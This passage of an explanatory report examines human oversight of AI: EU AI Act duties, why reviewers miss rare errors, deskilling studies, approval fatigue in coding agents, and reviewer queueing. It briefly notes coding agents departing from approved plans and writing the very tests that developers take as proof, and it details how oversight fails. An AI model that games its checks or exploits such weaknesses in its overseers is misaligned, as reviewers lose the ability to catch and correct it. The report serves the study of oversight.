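Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that *enables* overseers to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A vendor could therefore comply fully and a hospital could still give the job to someone with no time to do it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers such as the hospital. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that, even when they follow the instructions, it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

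Authority and support partly protect a radiologist who overrides the program. But neither article mentions how many scans she may have to review in an hour, and almost nothing in the text corresponds to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues see a partial substitute in the Act's penalties, which give organisations a reason to comply. They also criticise paragraph 4 as a loose collection that puts a specific device, the stop button, beside something as broad as understanding a system's limits. The gap about inputs shows what such a list can miss, since a radiologist may understand perfectly what "no bleed" means and not know that the scanner sent the program a blurred image.

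According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or area of use. If a lender's credit-scoring software is classed as high-risk, it would therefore remain so even if a clerk approved each mortgage.

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to anyone. They would have applied to many systems from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties without amending either article. The new dates depend on how the law classifies a system:

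- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety laws, listed in Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide, gives medical devices as an example, so this is the likely date for the head-scan program and the insulin pump.

The regulation identifies late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as problems. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duty that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification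 on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave compliance to later guidance.

A provider that lawfully sells a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. For example, a private clinic could buy a head-scan program in 2031 that Article 14 doesn't cover, because the vendor sold the first copy in 2027. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

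By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit Article 14 and neighbouring requirements for those products. The European Union has already moved machinery to sectoral rules, which are to incorporate matching requirements by August 2028.

### What the regulators advise

Until the standards arrive, organisations must rely on non-binding advice. The EDPS puts most of the work on organisations, which it says should give reviewers stable employment, reasonable hours and enough time for each judgement. Deciding whether a driver in a photograph is breaking the law, for example, takes longer than confirming that the photograph shows a person driving. Reviewers must also be able to override the system without fearing for their jobs.

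The briefing also recommends that systems show a confidence level for an output and refer cases they cannot handle to a person. For example, a program that assesses welfare claims should alert a person when a claimant's income records conflict. The EDPS wants organisations to treat decisions as automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, even if a person formally makes the decisions. This would stop the employer in the hiring example from describing its 0-to-100 score as mere advice.

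The EDPS also rejects human review as an excuse for deploying a poor system. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which in some cases recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. The providers had assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

A practical guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. Its most distinctive suggestion is a forced-error mode, in which the system deliberately produces a wrong output to test whether its users notice. Of the guide's measures, this comes closest to directly testing an overseer's knowledge and attention, though a hospital would have to ensure that no planted error reached a patient. AESIA also recommends training that ends with an assessment, and a governance team that includes managers,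 technicians, lawyers and auditors.

One of the guide's running examples is a smart insulin pump, which should explain its doses in medical terms to doctors, in technical terms to engineers and in plain language to patients. To show why oversight is necessary, AESIA imagines a faulty sensor causing a wrong dose that no doctor has supervised. But no doctor can supervise every dose, and the guide's requirement of a "human presence at some point in the process" would not by itself protect the patient. A more useful principle in the guide for this case is that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding its checks and governance must be.

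### Who takes the blame

Mandatory oversight may make things worse for the overseer. Ben Green examined 41 policy documents on the human oversight of algorithms. According to Sterz and colleagues, he argues that there is little evidence people can reliably do what such policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight may legitimise a flawed system. When that system causes harm, the overseer is the obvious person to blame, because preventing it was their job. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the overseer protects the technology and its makers rather than the people in the car.

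Official guidance can encourage organisations to blame the overseer. In its advice on automation bias, AESIA describes final responsibility for a prediction or decision as inherent to the people who interact with the system. A hospital could cite that passage to blame its radiologist. Elsewhere in the same guide, AESIA assigns final responsibility to the people responsible at the provider and at the organisation using the system.

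The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg is a harder case. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that this distraction kept her from acting in time. According to the EDPS, they also found that Uber's system did too little to ensure that she kept watch. She could have seen the road and braked, so either her self-control or her intentions failed, and which one it was affects who is to blame. If hours of uneventful driving would have worn down anyone's attention, much of the fault lies with those who designed the job, but more of it is hers if she simply chose to watch the show instead of the road. Sterz and colleagues find the same ambiguity in "learned carelessness", the habit of checking less after a long time without trouble. They also allow for shared responsibility, so finding the driver at fault would not clear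 Uber.

On their account, the radiologist was not morally responsible for the missed bleed if she lacked causal power, epistemic access or self-control. Overseers seem to judge themselves in a similar way. *Don't blame me (2026)* reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than those who had one. A court or an angry public may judge overseers differently, and Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their moral definition as a legal one.

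Defenders of mandatory oversight can reply that the law does not have to leave the burden on the individual. Article 26 obliges the hospital to provide competence, training, authority and support, and Article 14 obliges the vendor to make intervention possible. If the radiologist's correction sat unread until morning, an investigator could ask who designed the route for corrections and who accepted it. The EDPS likewise says that an organisation should not use a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

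This answer works well where the overseer lacked power or information, because an investigator can check afterwards whether a button worked or a screen showed the right slices. It works less well where she was tired, rushed or under pressure to agree. The hospital can produce a training certificate and a written policy that permits overrides, and Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff. The radiologist would probably have to prove that the workload made careful review impossible.

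Green's own remedy is stricter, requiring institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. For the head-scan program, the hospital would have to test its radiologists on scans with known errors, at the pace and hour of a real night shift. If they missed too many, the hospital could not count their review as a safeguard and would have to improve the program, change the radiologists' job or stop using the program at night.

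## How well people monitor automated decisions

Anthropic has run something close to the test that Green asks for, on people who supervise a software agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, and approved or rejected its commands as they came up. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, although all of them could read the command and had a working button to reject it.

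People miss such things for several reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

### Five ways that monitoring fails

Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks prescriptions with a program that proposes doses and flags dangerous combinations of drugs.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the program proposes the standard dose for a patient with failing kidneys. The pharmacist has read the kidney results, but she gives the program's figure more weight and approves it. A missing flag can mislead her in the same way if she treats it as proof that two drugs are safe together. The bias impairs the step from orientation to decision, because she has the information she needs but doesn't act on it.

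*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes justify. For example, a clinician who reviews automated doses may stop opening patients' kidney results after a year without a bad dose, so she no longer sees information she needs to catch an error. People with other work have to ration their attention, so some reduction in checking is sensible. An observer can call it complacency only if they know how much checking the job needs.

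*Loss of vigilance* is a decline in detection during a long period of watching. The pharmacist still opens every result and tries as hard as before, but in the third hour of a quiet night she fails to notice an abnormal one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person can keep effective watch for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

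*Loss of situation awareness* damages orientation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines situation awareness as perceiving and comprehending the relevant state of one's surroundings. For example, a program might adjust a patient's blood thinner by itself for three days and then hand the case to a pharmacist. She can see tonight's dose, but she doesn't know that the program has already raised it twice. This can happen even to someone who is alert and highly skilled.

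*Loss of skill*, or deskilling, usually takes the longest to develop. After two years with the program, the pharmacist is slow to work out a child's dose by hand when the system goes down. She may also have become worse at recognising a wrong dose while the system is running, so deskilling can affect orientation and decision as well as action.

Rest can restore vigilance within the same shift, and a good handover note can restore situation awareness in minutes, but neither restores a skill that someone has stopped using. The failures also make one another worse. For example, a pharmacist who stops opening charts loses track of her patients and, in time, gets out of practice at reading charts.

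### Why rare errors slip through

Even a reviewer with none of these problems will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as watching a radar screen, explains why.

In the simplest version, every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, $x$. For correct outputs, $x$ varies around 0. For wrong outputs it varies around a higher value, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"). Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer objects whenever $x$ is above a threshold $\lambda$, which gives

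$$\text{share of errors caught} = \Phi(d' - \lambda), \qquad \text{share of correct outputs rejected} = \Phi(-\lambda)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The value of $d'$ measures how well the reviewer can tell right from wrong, and $\lambda$ measures how much it takes to make her object. If a share $p$ of the outputs is wrong, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

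$$\lambda^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\right)$$

If half of a program's readings are wrong, a radiologist with a $d'$ of 2 who treats missed errors and false alarms as equally bad does best with a threshold of 1, and she catches 84% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, her best threshold rises to about 3.3, and she catches about 10%. Her eyesight and knowledge are the same in both cases, but she objects less readily to the better program because almost all her doubts about it turn out to be mistaken.

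In 1,000 scans with ten errors, she would correct about one. If she kept the lower threshold, she would catch eight but also overrule about 157 correct readings, so only one in 20 of her objections would be right. The lower threshold is still better if a missed bleed is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But a radiologist learns her threshold partly from experience, and she mostly experiences the embarrassment of false alarms, since she may never hear about the bleeds she missed.

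Fatigue instead lowers $d'$. At a threshold of 1, a drop in $d'$ from 2 to 1 cuts the share of errors a reviewer catches from 84% to 50%, while her false alarm rate stays at 16%. A hospital therefore has to count false alarms as well as misses to tell a tired reviewer from one who is reluctant to object. Anthropic does not report how often its testers rejected harmless commands, so its result could come from people who had stopped reading the commands or from people who read them but were reluctant to object.

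The model is a simplification, since real errors vary in how visible they are. Some show no sign on the reviewer's screen, and no threshold helps with those.

### What earlier experiments found

Writing before any of today's AI systems existed, Bainbridge used examples from industrial control rooms and cockpits to argue that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. The operator then faces the hardest cases out of practice and without a current understanding of what the system is doing. Hawley later described the same problem with the Patriot missile system.

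In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to see how people fared as automation took on more of a task. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, the boundary between the second and third functions in Parasuraman and colleagues' scheme. This suggests that a pharmacist is better prepared for a program's failures if it shows her a patient's falling kidney function than if it proposes a dose.

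Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked people recruited online, not judges or loan officers, to predict whether defendants would break their bail conditions and whether borrowers would repay, with the help of an algorithm's risk score. Across several ways of presenting the score, participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to its performance. Expertise gives only partial protection. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and others gave 265 doctors chest X-rays with written advice, some of it wrong. The wrong advice lowered the doctors' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be deference to advice in general.

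The broadest of these older studies is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covering 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining the two improved results when people alone outperformed the AI and worsened them when the AI alone outperformed people.

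That comparison uses a demanding standard, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy. A human-AI pair can fall short of it and still outperform the person working alone. The comparison also averages over all mistakes, while oversight of a high-risk system is mainly meant to catch the rare severe ones. Still, the pattern gives reason to doubt that a reviewer will improve a system that already outperforms her.

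### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. An AI program can draw a box on the screen around each suspected polyp. Hospitals judge how well doctors detect polyps by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

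Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after an AI program was introduced. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for other factors did not remove the association. But the study was not randomized, so a change in season or patient mix could explain some of the fall.

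A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the program, while they used it, and after the hospitals took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

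| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the program. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń's team measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary, in which case "deskilling" is a slightly misleading word. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far when the program was running. A doctor used to waiting for the program's box may also search less widely when the program is off, which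 would be a habit of attention, closer to complacency than to a lost skill.

The distinction offers hospitals limited reassurance, because most will keep the program. Their doctors, like the Polish doctors, will work with AI on most days and without it on some.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss either. The program hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have depended on it, and the interval for their odds ratio is wide enough to include a moderate decline. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) offers a small encouraging result on trainees. It looked back at the later work of six doctors and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI.

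### Approving an agent's commands

People who supervise AI agents leave more data than doctors do, because the software records each approval. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineer John Hughes describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were accepting 93% of the agent's permission requests at the time. The figure was later 97%, according to the announcement that reported the planted commands.

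If 999 of every 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so an approval rate this high does not prove carelessness. The planted command is much better evidence because the researchers knew it should be rejected. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Loss of vigilance or growing complacency would produce such a decline, but some of it may be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

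Anthropic published the test to argue for replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and programmers may well be more careful with their own files. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which probably kept them more alert than ordinary users.

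Many users no longer approve each command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. These users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, or outside it for any command that finishes before they look.

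Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the same move. Newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's researchers conclude that experienced users have changed their strategy and now watch for when they need to step in.

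The interruptions show that many of these people are paying some attention. In a sample of half a million, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But an agent that runs freely also has more chances to make mistakes, so a higher rate of interruption could reflect more errors as well as closer supervision. The data don't include the errors people missed. Among developers who built their own systems on Anthropic's models, people were also less involved in harder work, playing some part in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

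### Reading the plan instead of the work

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. Some of the plan rejections are probably requests for changes, but a person who asks for changes has at least read the plan. The programmers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) likewise did most of their supervision during planning, to save themselves work later. Some had the agent interview them for missing details, and others had several agents criticise the same plan.

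Oversight weakens when a reviewer takes an approved plan as proof of what the agent then did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Several judged the finished work largely by the plan, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." Most rarely watched an agent while it ran.

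Agents often depart from their plans. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of the plan. A standard plan helped the agent fix more faults, and periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations, but the agent did worse with a poor plan than with none. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of how developers and agents plan together, concludes from this research that a plan does not guarantee faithful execution. A developer who reviews the plan therefore still has to compare it with a record of the agent's actions. Approving a bad plan may also lead to worse results than not asking for one.

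Dhanorkar and colleagues found similar shortcuts. Developers took passing tests as proof that code was correct, though the agent had sometimes written the tests too. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent because they couldn't judge its work themselves. One developer, who had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

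The same interviews include a clear example of lost situation awareness. A developer who wanted to change something like a font size in a program that an agent had written spent "quite a bit of time" working out where to do it. Others complained that they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code too.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read, and they are right that no developer could do without them entirely. Still, one participant read and approved every line of his serious work because colleagues would rely on him to know what it did. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and all 17 were regular users who mostly gave their agents small tasks. Oversight is presumably no easier for people with less experience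 or with agents that run for hours.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues use findings like these to argue that, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Agents can take wrong actions that are costly or irreversible. Tests cannot cover every sequence of steps beforehand, and a review of the finished output comes too late, so somebody has to supervise while the agent works.
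2. That supervision requires attention, situation awareness, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
3. Long use of automation wears these capacities down, because people get fewer occasions to exercise them.
4. Developers and employers do little to counteract the decline, and often speed it up. They present agents' work in large volumes and in a fluent, confident style, and they ask for approval again and again.
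5. The person who supervises an agent therefore becomes steadily less able to do so.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a potential feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour smooth but superficial plans, which tire and mislead reviewers further. They do not show that this has happened.

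The first two premises are fairly secure, though an agent does not need live supervision if someone can undo everything it does. The fourth fits what developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues. The argument depends mostly on the third. The fall from 17% to 5% supports it within a single session, but over months the colonoscopy studies conflict. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but that does not establish whether they would later miss an error.

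The evidence also does not fully match the slogan, because the colonoscopists and essay writers were using AI to do a task, not supervising it. The harm may have come from doing less of the work themselves, so a reviewer who spent half her week doing the same work unaided might lose nothing by supervising in the other half. Mitchell and colleagues say their concern is people who both use and oversee AI, as most people who run coding agents do. Their argument applies less well to a full-time inspector.

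Mitchell and colleagues also reply to three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. That difference is real, but the evidence on the Norwegian doctors and on the experienced users who interrupt more often supports the objection more than Mitchell and colleagues allow, at least for some people and some skills.

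Better explanations and logs can help people monitor automated decisions, but they are only a partial solution. Users seldom study explanations closely, an explanation can itself be wrong, and no display can make up for a shift that is too long. The case against relying on explanations seems strong, because they give a tired person one more thing to read.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on human preferences cannot produce it if the humans approve outputs without looking at them. Other methods might still produce it, but an organisation cannot use its reviewers' approvals as evidence that the reviewers are no longer needed.

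On balance, the evidence suggests that people who approve a long series of mostly harmless actions catch few of the harmful ones and get worse as the series goes on. It is still unclear whether months of this work leave them permanently less capable.

### Remedies for the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues list some two dozen remedies and test none of them. A few have a record from elsewhere.

One way to keep a reviewer from simply anchoring on a program's recommendation is to have her write down her own answer before she sees it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried this in 2021 with 199 participants who were choosing ingredients for healthier meals. They also tried making people wait for the AI's suggestion or click to ask for it. Such measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Writing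 down an answer first suits a radiologist, who can read a scan by herself, but it is hard to apply when a reviewer is checking an agent's two-hundredth command and has no answer of her own.

Designers can add deliberate friction to an agent by requiring explicit confirmation before a consequential step, or by asking the reviewer what assumption her approval depends on. The experiment with meals is some evidence for this approach, but the results for Claude Code suggest that friction becomes less effective if it comes at every step. Designers would do better to let trivial actions through and group related ones into a single decision. People rejected 39% of plans but 3% of commands, which hints that they think harder about fewer, larger questions. None of these studies tested whether reviewers would catch a dangerous step planted in a plan.

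*Breaks and rotation.* William Helton and Paul Russell (2015) interrupted people during a vigilance task and found that complete rest restored their performance better than switching to another task. Giving tired reviewers a break may therefore help more than rotating them to another screen. Rotation can also give people regular periods of doing the work themselves.

Practice without AI is the obvious remedy for loss of skill, but the evidence for it is indirect. The Norwegian doctors detected about as many polyps after the AI was removed as before it was introduced, which is consistent with unaided work preserving or restoring skill. But no trial in this group assigned some doctors to regular days without AI and compared them with others. Without such a trial, hospitals have to guess how many days are enough, and on each of those days, inexperienced doctors' patients go without a program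 that helps find more polyps.

*Planted errors* have the longest record of practical use. Airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags and record whether the screener notices. AESIA suggests something similar with its forced-error mode. Planting errors measures performance and also makes errors more common. For the radiologist with a $d'$ of 2, raising the share of wrong readings from 1% to 5% would lower her best threshold to about 2.5, and she would catch about 32% of the errors instead of 10%. She would also overrule more correct readings, roughly seven in every thousand. The gain depends on the planted errors resembling real ones, and the hospital may not know how to imitate a fault it has never seen.

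Employers could also track how long each review takes and how often a reviewer disagrees. A falling review time with an unchanged approval rate would be a warning sign. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this is workplace surveillance, and that people will adjust to whatever the employer measures. For example, a reviewer who knows they are being timed can leave the window open for a minute before clicking "approve".

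## Time and reviewer capacity

An alert, skilled reviewer can still fail because a case reaches her too late. To prevent harm, four steps have to fit inside the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment when nobody can prevent or undo the harm any more:

$$T_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} \le T_{\text{window}}$$

Suppose the hospital's security agent needs approval before it disables an account, and a thief with a nurse's password needs about ten minutes to find and copy the patient database. The agent's request waits in a queue for four minutes. The security officer then spends three minutes reading the login records and phoning the ward, one minute deciding, and one minute disabling the account and ending the open session. The whole process takes nine minutes, so she stops the thief in time. If another case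 had kept her busy for two more minutes, the thief would have copied the database before she disabled the account.

The time available to respond starts at the first sign of trouble, before the request reaches the officer. If there are ten minutes in total and the agent takes three to flag the login, the officer has seven left. A hospital that measures only its officers' response times will not notice the agent's delay.

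A good control panel can let a reviewer act within seconds, but understanding a decision is much harder to speed up without becoming superficial. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) cite reports from an active conflict in which officers spent as little as twenty seconds reviewing an AI targeting system's outputs before approving them, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Reviews that short can meet almost any deadline, but the officers did not examine how the system had classified the person.

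### Enough reviewer time

The timing condition concerns a single case. For a whole stream of cases, Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a volume condition:

$$V \times L \le C$$

Here $V$ is the number of outputs people must review in a given period, $L$ is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and $C$ is the reviewer time available. If the agent sends 20 requests an hour and each takes five minutes to review, the hospital needs 100 minutes of review every hour, so it needs two officers.

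The condition has to include the words "at the required depth", because otherwise an organisation could always meet it by giving each case less time. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, but patent offices provide unusually good evidence of what happens when $L$ falls.

An American patent examiner spends about 19 hours on an application, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the allotted time by 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so the promoted examiners were not getting easier ones. As their time fell by roughly half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and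 raised fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which take especially long to prepare. Their grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since holders of American patents became less likely to win protection for the same inventions in Europe and Japan.

A second study tested the effect in the other direction, after the patent office gave all examiners two more hours per application in 2010. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, found that signs of validity then improved for patents on secondary features of drugs, such as how a patient takes them. For patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check, they found no effect from the promotions that cut examiners' time. Some reviews evidently get more time than they need, and an organisation can test which ones.

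American law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who cannot find and explain a fault in time has to grant the patent. Haste therefore leads to wrong approvals, not wrong rejections. A reviewer who must let an AI agent proceed unless she can say what is wrong is in the same position. But the examiners had hours rather than minutes, and most of what they read was written by people rather than AI systems, so the direction of the effect probably generalizes to AI oversight better than its size does.

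### How long a case waits

Two officers satisfy the volume condition with 20 minutes an hour to spare, but they can still answer too late because escalations do not arrive at even intervals. Queueing theory gives the expected delay. Suppose escalations arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and $c$ reviewers share one queue and each complete $\mu$ cases an hour.

While all the reviewers are busy, new cases lengthen the queue at rate $\lambda$ and finished ones shorten it at rate $c\mu$. In the long run, the queue must grow from $n$ cases to $n+1$ as often as it shrinks back, so a queue of $n+1$ is $\lambda/c\mu$ times as likely as a queue of $n$. Averaged over all these lengths, a newcomer who has to wait needs $1/(1-\lambda/c\mu)$ cases to finish first, and the team finishes one every $1/c\mu$ hours. The product of the two is $1/(c\mu-\lambda)$. Cases that find a free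 reviewer do not wait at all, so the average over all cases is

$$W = \frac{P(\text{wait})}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

$P(\text{wait})$ is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer occupied. It rises as reviewers spend more of their time busy. For the same workload per person, it is lower in a larger team because six people are less likely than two to all be busy. The denominator is the team's spare capacity. If $\lambda$ reaches $c\mu$, spare capacity is zero and the queue grows without limit.

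For the hospital, $\lambda$ is 20, and reviews averaging five minutes make $\mu$ 12.

| Officers | Time each is busy | P(wait) | Average wait | Cases that wait over 5 minutes | Cases unfinished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 76% | 11.4 minutes | 54% | 56% |
| 3 | 56% | 30% | 1.1 minutes | 8% | 19% |
| 4 | 42% | 10% | 0.2 minutes | 1% | 15% |

With two officers, the average wait alone is longer than the ten-minute window. A third officer cuts the average wait by about 90%. But a five-minute review leaves only five minutes for waiting, and 8% of cases still wait longer than that.

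The last column is worse because the formula assumes many short reviews and a few very long ones. Nearly 14% of reviews take more than ten minutes even if they start at once, so adding officers cannot bring the share of late cases below that. The hospital would have to shorten the long reviews, perhaps by giving its officers the ward rotas so they don't have to phone.

If every review took exactly five minutes, waits would be roughly half as long, so this assumption can be too pessimistic. Most of the other assumptions make the estimated waits too short. The formula treats requests as independent, but one successful fraudulent email can expose many passwords at once. If 20 requests arrive together, three officers take about 28 minutes on average to reach the last one. The formula also assumes that officers take no breaks, have no other duties and never have a closed case come back.

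It also assumes that a long queue doesn't affect people's speed or judgement. More elaborate models often share this weakness. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models an AI system whose reliability drifts and whose escalations form a queue, but it treats human work as perfect and constant and names fatigue as a subject for later research.

### Escalation rules and staffing

Besanson (2026) argues that organisations have to make two decisions together: which cases go to a person and how many people to employ. Often, different departments make them. Besanson's paper, *SARC*, presents a framework for building legal and other limits into the software around an agent. In its main example, a purchasing agent must hold every order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves, changes or refuses it. If the manager doesn't respond within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order.

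If the company lowers the threshold to €20,000, more orders reach the managers, and waits grow faster than the number of orders as the managers run out of spare time. Escalation provides human oversight in practice only if staff can respond in time, so Besanson requires each escalation rule to state its time window and applies the queueing formula above to check whether the staff can meet it.

The check is too lenient because it compares the *average* wait with the window. The hospital's three officers pass easily, although about one case in five finishes late. A stricter check would limit the share of late cases. Besanson also suggests addressing a slow queue by "tightening" the escalation rule so that the agent escalates earlier. This gives each case more time but, as Besanson notes, sends more cases to the same people, so it helps only if the extra time outweighs the extra waiting.

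The company chose the 600-second deadline, and an order for office chairs could probably wait until the afternoon. The hospital, however, cannot control how fast a thief works. Besanson tested the framework on simulated purchases, which do not show how real managers would cope.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would go further by fixing the permitted rate of escalation in the agent's mandate. If escalations surge, the system narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing reduces the reviewers' workload, but a second approver adds to it. If two officers review each of the hospital's 20 cases, the work takes 200 minutes an hour, and a team of three has only 180.

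A load limit can also apply to reviewers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend a maximum number of reviews per person per period for each risk level. The organisation tracks how long cases have been in the queue, how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the system and how many planted errors they catch. When the load passes the limit, the organisation must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

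Choosing the limit requires some measurement. Reid and colleagues suggest, in effect, giving reviewers the same difficult cases twice, once with ample time to establish the right answers and once at the normal working pace. If a hospital's officers recognise 18 of 20 stolen accounts when unhurried but only 11 on a normal shift, they miss seven more because of the pace. Naito suggests that institutions plot error rates against daily workload and keep the workload below the point where errors begin to rise. Neither source reports a trial of its proposal, but both proposals use records that many organisations already keep.

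### Tired reviewers and hurried ones

Two models from 2026 drop the assumption that reviewers stay the same under load. Both are calculations, and neither involved human reviewers.

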